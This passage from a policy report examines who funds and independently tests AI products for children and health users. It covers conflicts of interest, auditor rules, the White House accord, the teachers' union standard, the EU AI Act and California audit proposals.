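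The Youth AI Safety Institute relies on donations from investors, charitable foundations and companies, and began with an annual budget of $20 million. The industry donors are Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The institute discloses in *We're crash-testing AI* that some donors make products it tests.

According to Common Sense Media, the Institute alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and donors have no control over what it publishes. Current employees and affiliates of donors and partner organisations can't sit on its board of advisers. These are sensible rules, but the launch statement doesn't say how much each donor gives, so a reader can't tell whether the Institute could manage without OpenAI's or Anthropic's money.

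The technology blogger John Gruber liked the idea of the Institute but not its funding. Gruber (2026) accepted that someone has to pay the bills, but wrote, "color me skeptical about the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors." He was responding to Geoffrey Fowler, who had just left journalism to join the Institute. Fowler had written that donors get no say over what it publishes, and that Jeff Bezos's ownership of the *Washington Post* had not affected Fowler's criticism of Amazon there.

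When Hendrix asked him about the conflict, Bruce Reed said that Common Sense Media had earned its independence over 20 years of rating products whose makers often yelled at it, and that people could judge the Institute by the rigour of its work. He said he would be glad if the government did the testing, but that this was hard for governments to do, the current one was "not in the mood", and technology companies' money had considerable influence in politics.

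Reed is right that the ratings are better evidence than a promise. These are the overall ratings of some well-known products, including those given before the Institute launched in May 2026.

| Product | Is the maker linked to a donor? | Rating | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, OpenAI Foundation | High risk | October 2025 |
| Sora, a video generator | Yes, OpenAI Foundation | Unacceptable | October 2025 |
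| Grok | No | Unacceptable | January 2026 |
| Claude | Yes, Anthropic | Moderate | March 2026 |
| Gemini for schools | No | High | By May 2026 |
| Google Search's AI features | No | Unacceptable | July 2026 |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Yes, OpenAI Foundation | Unacceptable | After the launch |

OpenAI's donation to the Youth AI Safety Institute clearly didn't buy it a good rating. The Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed doubts about the product before the Institute tested it. The test then found a serious fault in how the product handles age. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

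Claude has the mildest rating in the table, and its maker, Anthropic, is a donor. The rating could be mild because Claude is safer. It also came six weeks before the Institute's launch, though Anthropic may already have been discussing a donation by then. Seven ratings of such different products aren't enough to show whether donors get gentler treatment. A better check would be to remove the product names from a sample of transcripts and ask a team with no AI company funding to score them again. If that team was consistently harsher than the Institute on donors' products, but not on other companies', readers would have good reason to suspect bias.

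Donors could also influence the Institute without changing any scores. An evaluator worried about next year's budget may test a donor's product later than a rival's, or choose a pass mark that the donor can meet. Publishing the test schedule and pass marks in advance would make this harder. So would multi-year gifts that the donor can't withdraw after a bad rating.

### The dispute over health AI laboratories

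The Coalition for Health AI faced a similar objection to its proposed national network of testing laboratories. In 2024, Republican members of Congress complained that laboratories tied to the coalition's larger members could judge the products of smaller competitors.

A start-up would have had reason to worry even if the laboratories were scrupulous, because testing can reveal a product's design to an organisation that works with its rivals. But the hospitals with the most data and the best technical staff also tend to develop AI or work closely with companies that do. Excluding all of them would have left few laboratories able to do the work. A narrower rule could have barred a laboratory only from testing products that compete with those of its owners or partners.

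The coalition also lost political support. Under President Biden, federal health officials had backed the idea of testing laboratories, but in 2025, under President Trump, the health department distanced itself from the coalition. Now that the laboratories have been dropped, the coalition's chief executive promotes state sandboxes, which put a public body in charge instead of an alliance of large organisations. The sandboxes don't settle who collects and analyses the results, and a company that does this for its own product still has a conflict of interest.

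### Rules for independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose rules for auditors of frontier AI companies, most of them borrowed from financial auditing:

- The lead auditor holds no shares in the company, and everyone else on the team discloses any that they hold.
- The fee doesn't depend on the result, and no single client provides too much of the auditor's income.
- The auditor keeps its audits strictly separate from other services, such as consulting.
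- People who move between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction, wait for a set period before they work on that company's audits.
- Contracts use standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor that demands less access.
- An oversight body inspects auditors' work and can withdraw their accreditation.

The last rule is modeled on the board that the United States created to oversee financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. A similar board for AI would need its own protection from the companies and auditors it oversees.

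The rule about income is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are few companies to audit. Other fields often limit the fees from any one client to 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly total. If every client pays the same amount, an auditor needs at least seven clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit, and there may not be ten frontier companies willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take other kinds of work. An evaluator of school products could meet the ordinary limits much more easily, since hundreds of companies sell such products.

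The proposal doesn't set a limit for donors, but the same reasoning applies to them. For the Youth AI Safety Institute, 15% of the annual budget would be $3 million. If the institute published each donor's share, parents could see whether any AI company gave more than that.

The rule about shares is awkward too, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them and still own shares, which can be hard to sell while a company is private. The proposal would let such people do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who owns no shares. This is a reasonable compromise if the report includes their names and tasks. Otherwise a lead auditor could sign conclusions that a shareholder had written.

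### Who has the means to evaluate?

An evaluator can follow all of these rules and still depend on someone else to run its tests. Adan and colleagues therefore rated African projects that controlled only the design of their tests as partially independent at most. They acknowledge that this rating follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

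Only two of the 12 projects reached "high independence", and neither needed a large budget. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips for one of its studies. A South African team used its universities' hardware, rented some additional computing, and relied on volunteers to label data. By contrast, the IrokoBench team, which built a set of tests in African languages, had to apply separately to five providers for computing credits that would expire.

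The form of support therefore matters as well as the amount. A foundation can't easily take back a grant it has paid after an embarrassing result, whereas a company can withdraw free access. But even the grants ran out, and none of the 12 projects had a permanent team with its own computers and several years of funding. An evaluator needs all of these to retest products after every major update.

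Wealthy countries can lack control too. In three joint tests by government AI institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Canada chose that role.

The choice of evaluator can affect what a test misses. In one of the joint exercises, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya's institute had not built the scoring tools. A company selling the homework chatbot in Nairobi could get a misleading result if its evaluator used the same kind of scoring.

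### Too few people with both kinds of expertise

Few people are experts in both AI and child development, or in both AI and medicine. A child psychiatrist may recognise that a friendly reply encourages a girl to keep starving herself, but may not know that the chatbot could answer differently if sent the same message again. An engineer would run the prompt 20 times but might miss the coded phrase that made the girl's message alarming.

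The specialist evaluators are also small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it was set up to study dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its budget and expertise are not easy to redirect to homework chatbots.

For now, the practical answer is to combine teams. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, works with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab and two AI evaluators, Transluce and Humane Intelligence. One lead evaluator should take responsibility for the whole report, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Otherwise the engineers and the clinicians may each assume that the other group has checked something.

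The workload is large but manageable. Under the example standard for the homework chatbot, two scorers need 150 hours each to test one product. Testing 200 school products once a year would take 60,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 38 people. Trained scorers could do most of this, with a clinician reviewing one conversation in ten. The clinicians' share would then be 3,000 hours, or about two full-time posts. Clinicians would also have to write the scenarios and settle disputed cases, so more than two would be needed, but a country could find enough of them.

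AI could also do some of the scoring. The evaluator would first need to check the AI's scores against clinicians' scores, separately for each language and age group. The evaluator would also need to choose the scoring model carefully, because using ChatGPT to grade ChatGPT, or a donor's model to grade the donor's rivals, would bring back the conflict of interest that the other rules are meant to remove.

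Universities are the most obvious place to find more evaluators, since many already employ computer scientists, psychologists and doctors. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did the back-checks and never competed with the auditors for plants. University teams could do back-checks for AI products, if they disclose any funding from the makers. Rescoring another team's transcripts would also be good training for a new evaluator, who could compare each score with an experienced clinician's and ask about the differences.

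## Should testing be voluntary, written into contracts or required by law?

A company that expects a bad result has little reason to pay into a testing fund or let someone else choose its evaluator. Whether it can refuse depends on whether testing is voluntary, demanded by a buyer in a contract, or required by law.

| Route | Leading example | Who can enforce it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
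| Voluntary | White House accord | Nobody outside the companies | Mainly frontier models |
| Contract | Teachers' union standard | Districts that adopt it, and the union's training academy | Products made for schools |
| Law | EU AI Act | Regulators, with fines | Models and some products |

None of these three requires an independent evaluator to check whether a homework chatbot notices a child's distress or teaches any algebra.

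### The White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

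The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that had not yet tested anything. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat.

The auditors will probably pay little attention to products for children. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". That is a serious danger, but an auditor could study it without ever testing ChatGPT on a teenager's account. The small company that sells the homework chatbot hasn't signed the accord. It would benefit only if an auditor found a weakness in the model it rents and the large developer passed on the finding.

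Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation. For now, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

In August the administration and leading AI companies agreed on a separate voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. Secrecy may be reasonable for tests of whether a model can help build a weapon. But a school can't rely on a review without knowing which models it covered or what they had to do to pass.

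### A standards body run by AI companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the draft executive order for one did not win enough support within the administration.

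Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the work needs expensive computing and highly skilled staff.

His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, and a government agency supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. Under the current plan, by contrast, the AI authority would have no government oversight, and its founders have not set out how it would enforce its rules, so an AI company that disliked a result might just leave.

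Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that the authority will be too powerful. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to large companies writing them alone. He competes with those companies, but his objection is reasonable. If the authority certified only auditors whose methods suited its founders' models, a smaller rival could fail an audit because its model worked differently, even if the model was safe.

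### OpenAI's proposed youth institute

Unlike these two plans, OpenAI's call for an international youth safety institute, made before the G7 summit in June 2026, is mainly about children. OpenAI suggests either creating a new body or giving a national AI institute a global mandate. The institute would share research, evidence and guidance, and help to raise standards over time. The proposal doesn't give the institute the power to test a product against the maker's wishes or take one off the market.

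One of the same document's nine principles goes much further, calling for independent audits based on common standards, so that an audit in one country could count in another. It also asks for laws that let governments check whether companies' safeguards work. In November, OpenAI again supported "enforceable protections" for young people, listing regular risk assessments and meaningful accountability, but it didn't mention independent audits. That omission matters because a company can do a risk assessment itself.

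### The teachers' union standard

Contracts have produced more detailed obligations. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has 1.8 million members, negotiated the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), which Microsoft signed on 7 September 2026 and Anthropic accepted in November. The full text is from the National Academy for AI Instruction, the AFT's training centre for teachers.

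| Principle | What the company must do | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No training on school data | Keep pupils' and teachers' data out of model training, except for narrow safety purposes | None |
| 2. Collect little data | Avoid tracking, profiling and biometrics | None |
| 3. Customers own their data | Let schools export and delete it | None |
| 4. Human oversight | Publish known limits, ban companion features and evaluate its own safeguards against harmful content | None |
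| 5. Accountability | Report data breaches within 72 hours | Certificates for security, privacy and AI management |
| 6. Security | Control access and encrypt data | Yearly attempt by outsiders to break in |
| 7. Openness to families | Explain the product in plain language | None |
| 8. Equity and accessibility | Test with diverse pupils and disclose gaps | One independent study |
| 9. No unwanted features | Give notice of major changes and let schools control them | None |
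| 10. Long-term care of data | Keep the most important promises after the contract ends | None |

The agreement requires third-party audits, as the AFT told ABC News (*Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*, 2026), but most of them cover how the company protects data and manages its systems. A product could pass all of them and still ignore a suicidal pupil's distress and continue with a maths lesson.

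The fourth principle comes closest to testing for this. It requires the company itself to evaluate its protections against content on self-harm, suicide, abuse and violence, including what happens in a crisis, but the standard sets no pass mark. The academy's privacy officer must review these safeguards before the academy uses a product itself. This second-party scrutiny is useful, but it need not include sending the product any test messages.

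Microsoft also lacks the only required certificate that is specifically about AI. The deadline for getting it is 31 December 2027, nearly 16 months into a two-year agreement. Even that certificate would cover how Microsoft manages AI, much as the Joint Commission's covers how a hospital manages it.

The independent study in the eighth principle is a better precedent because its conditions are close to those a good product evaluation would need. The company has to pay for the study within 12 months, but the academy or an independent academic institution chooses the researchers, who control the questions, methods and publication. The company can't delay or edit the result.

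The study covers only fairness and accessibility, so researchers could truthfully report that a tutor treated all groups of pupils alike even if it taught them all equally badly. School districts can't enforce the requirement, because the company owes it only to the academy. Extending the same arrangement to crisis responses and learning would fill the largest gap in the standard without much new legal drafting.

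### Which products and schools the contract covers

The standard applies to generative AI products designed and marketed mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose search, communication and productivity tools, even when schools use them. Google has not signed, and even if it did, the standard might not cover AI Overview, which appears in an ordinary search engine. Anthropic's protections apply to a product called Claude for Teachers (Sparks, 2026, *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude*), which is a different product from the ordinary Claude a pupil might open at home.

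Under the standard's text, a school district has to ask for the protections, and Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, likewise describes them as terms that districts can add. But Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the standard would apply from 1 November to all schools with Microsoft contracts, ABC News reported. By early December about two dozen districts had expressed interest, Keierleber reports. That is about one in 500 of the roughly 13,000 districts in the United States.

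A district that adds the terms gets legal rights, including the right to seek damages. The academy's powers are weaker. It can't remove a company from the standard just because a repair is unfinished, as long as the company is working on it diligently. It must usually give a company five business days to comment before naming it in a public statement about its removal. A company can leave with 60 days' notice, although its promise not to train on school data is permanent. The academy, the union or a district that has adopted the terms can still go to court at once over a serious threat to pupils' safety.

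The academy has a conflict of interest too. ABC News reports that it launched with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would have to enforce the standard against two of its funders. A district's lawyers don't have that conflict, but they may not have the time or expertise to discover a breach.

### Objections from parents and campaigners

Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in Brooklyn who has campaigned against AI in New York's classrooms, told Keierleber that the standard was "a giant nothingburger" because it did not adequately address AI's effects on children's well-being and learning. Her criticism is too harsh about well-being, since the standard bans features designed to foster emotional attachment. But she is largely right about learning, because none of the ten principles requires evidence that pupils learn more with a product than without it.

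In Verghese's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against marketing to children, calls the protections important. But its director, Josh Golin, argues that the agreement avoids the question of whether pupils should use AI products at all, that schools cannot enforce it, and that it doesn't protect children who use the same company's products at night. He wants an industry-wide law that state attorneys general and individuals could enforce.

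He goes too far in saying there is "no evidence" that AI products teach children effectively, because a few trials have found gains. His point about enforcement is stronger. A district with one part-time lawyer is unlikely to sue Microsoft over a missing safeguard, especially if its teachers use Microsoft's software every day.

Golin also fears that schools will see good privacy terms and conclude that they should use the product. The standard's description of itself as a "seal of excellence" makes that mistake more likely. TRUSTe's customers misread its privacy seal in much the same way.

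Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), hopes the contract's safeguards will one day be "embedded in law", according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026). The AFT says it acted because there were no meaningful federal or state rules on AI in schools. The union doesn't regard the contract as a substitute for law, and Microsoft also describes it as a stopgap.

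### When European law accepts a company's own test

The EU's AI Act shows that a law can be demanding without requiring outside testing. It classes some AI systems used in education as high-risk, including those that decide admissions, assess what pupils have learned or monitor exams for cheating. A homework chatbot that only explains fractions may fall outside this group, but one that also assesses each pupil and uses the result to decide what to teach next probably falls within it.

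The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, keep technical records, provide for human oversight and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. But for education, the maker itself checks that it has met the requirements, signs a declaration and puts the European CE mark on the product. In ISO's terms this is a first-party declaration, although a false one can lead to a fine. The maker has considerable freedom to choose the measures and thresholds, so two AI tutors could carry the same mark after passing very different tests.

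Medical devices get more outside scrutiny. European rules generally require software that informs diagnosis or treatment to be assessed by a "notified body", an organisation that a government has authorised for this work. The AI Act adds its requirements to that assessment. But a notified body spends much of its time examining the maker's records and quality system, and the maker chooses and pays it.

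The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the education rules and August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power under the Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do an evaluation and can demand technical access for them. These powers go well beyond the White House accord, because the company can't choose the evaluator or decline the test.

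But these powers are for examining models. The Commission could find a weakness in the model behind the homework chatbot, but that wouldn't reveal whether the small company had switched off the parental alerts.

### Health chatbots and the maker's stated purpose

In the United States, whether health software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, which the FDA judges mainly from the maker's claims. Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can check the basis for its advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, so a consumer chatbot marketed as able to diagnose asthma would probably need FDA review.

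A rule that depends on what makers claim their product does may not cover a chatbot that claims only to help people understand health information. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's health features as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet someone struggling to breathe may ask it whether to go to hospital, and the answer can matter as much as a doctor's. The rule gives makers an incentive to claim less, which is useful if it makes patients more cautious but doesn't make the advice safer.

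FDA review would not necessarily include an independent test either, because the agency mostly examines evidence the maker supplies. It can also clear many devices because they are similar enough to one already on sale. A law on consumer chatbots could instead require testing for any common and dangerous use, whatever the maker says the product is for. Usage records would show which uses those are. If 1% of a chatbot's 10 million weekly users asked about urgent symptoms, that would be 100,000 people a week.

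### California's attempts to require audits

California has come closer to requiring outside audits of AI for children. An early version of Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, would have required companies to undergo regular third-party audits, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill became law in October 2025. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to report on it to the state each year from July 2027. It also lets people sue if a violation harms them.

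That same month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that Common Sense Media had supported. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom worried that this could amount to a complete ban for minors. His worry was reasonable, since no tester can establish that a chatbot is incapable of giving a harmful reply. If the law instead required chatbots to stay below a stated failure rate, companies could meet the requirement and testers could check it.

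In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had been promoting rival ballot measures, agreed to support a single one. It proposed independent audits of child safety, with reports to the state's attorney general. Unlike the teachers' contract, this would have put auditors' findings before an official with the power to act on them.

The alliance was awkward because Common Sense Media rates OpenAI's products, while the OpenAI Foundation helps pay for Common Sense Media's testing institute. A large company and an established tester may both benefit from a law that is expensive for smaller companies to follow and hard for new testers to work under. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason for legislators to let someone other than its backers decide who qualifies as an auditor.

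### Can voluntary testing expose the worst products?

Supporters of voluntary schemes can argue that such schemes take effect faster than legislation. Microsoft signed the teachers' standard in September and offered its terms to every district by November. The AI Act became law in 2024, and under the Commission's proposal its education rules might not apply until more than three years later.

There is also an economic argument that voluntary testing can expose bad products. Suppose four chatbots are worth $30, $20, $10 and nothing per pupil, and a maker can pay $3 per pupil for a test that reveals its chatbot's worth. If schools can't tell the chatbots apart, they will pay the average, $15. The maker of the $30 chatbot takes the test, because it can then charge $30 and keep $27 after paying for the test. The remaining three are worth $10 on average, so the maker of the $20 chatbot takes the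 test too. The last two are worth $5 on average, so the maker of the $10 chatbot also takes it. Schools can then infer that the untested chatbot is worthless.

Economists call this unravelling, and it depends on the test being cheap. If the test cost $6 per pupil, the maker of the $10 chatbot would keep only $4 after testing and would do better to skip the test and charge $5. Buyers also have to know that the test exists and treat a missing result as bad news. A school district with a purchasing office can do that, but a fourteen-year-old who downloads a free companion app probably won't, and a free app has no price to lower when people suspect it is bad. Voluntary testing is therefore least likely to work for some of the products that worry parents most.

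An evaluator that tests products without permission, as the Youth AI Safety Institute does, partly solves this problem. A company can't avoid a bad rating by declining to take part, but it can still refuse to provide usage records or fix what the evaluator finds.

### The case against a legal mandate

A legal mandate covers companies that would never volunteer for testing, but it can keep a bad test in place. If legislators had required chatbots to respond well to single crisis messages in 2025, they would have chosen the kind of test that chatbots already did well on and missed their failures in long conversations. Changing the law might have taken years, whereas the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could add a harder crash test whenever its engineers found a new weakness.

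The usual remedy is to divide the work between legislators and a technical body. Legislators decide which products need a test, who assigns the evaluator, what the evaluator publishes and what happens after a failure. The technical body chooses the test conversations and pass marks, and revises them every year. It needs protection from industry pressure, or companies that lost the argument over the law will influence the tests and pass marks.

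Mandates can also favour large companies. If a test costs $50,000 a year, a maker with 5,000 pupils pays $10 per pupil, while one with a million pays 5 cents. A charge based on sales would remove most of this advantage. Exempting small companies would be simpler but riskier, since a child in crisis needs a good reply however few users the product has.

A legal requirement also does little if the tests are dishonest. A court ordered Gujarat's factories to file audits, but their auditors still reported far less pollution than there was. Hairdryer makers followed a standard that was formally voluntary, partly because the government recalled dryers that didn't comply. In both cases, independent checks and consequences mattered more than whether the first test was compulsory.

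### What could a government require first?

A state could start by forbidding its school districts to buy AI products for pupils unless an independent evaluator had tested them for the most serious harms. This would be legally simpler than regulating every product on sale, and companies that wanted to sell to the districts would have to comply. It would also spare small districts from negotiating with Microsoft or Anthropic. The teachers' standard already allows districts to ask for terms that go beyond it, so a large district could add such a requirement without waiting for the state.

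Purchasing rules don't protect a child at home, so apps that children use there would need a broader law. It makes sense to begin with crisis responses, sexual content and dangerous advice, because testers can check these in weeks and most people agree on what counts as a serious failure.

It is harder to require proof that pupils learn more with a product before it is sold. A trial takes months and needs pupils to use the product, so a strict rule would keep new tutors out of the classrooms where researchers could test them. A government could instead allow sales for limited trials and require every seller to state plainly whether an independent study has found that pupils learn more with the product. Sellers of most AI tutors on the market in 2026 would have to state that no independent study has found this.
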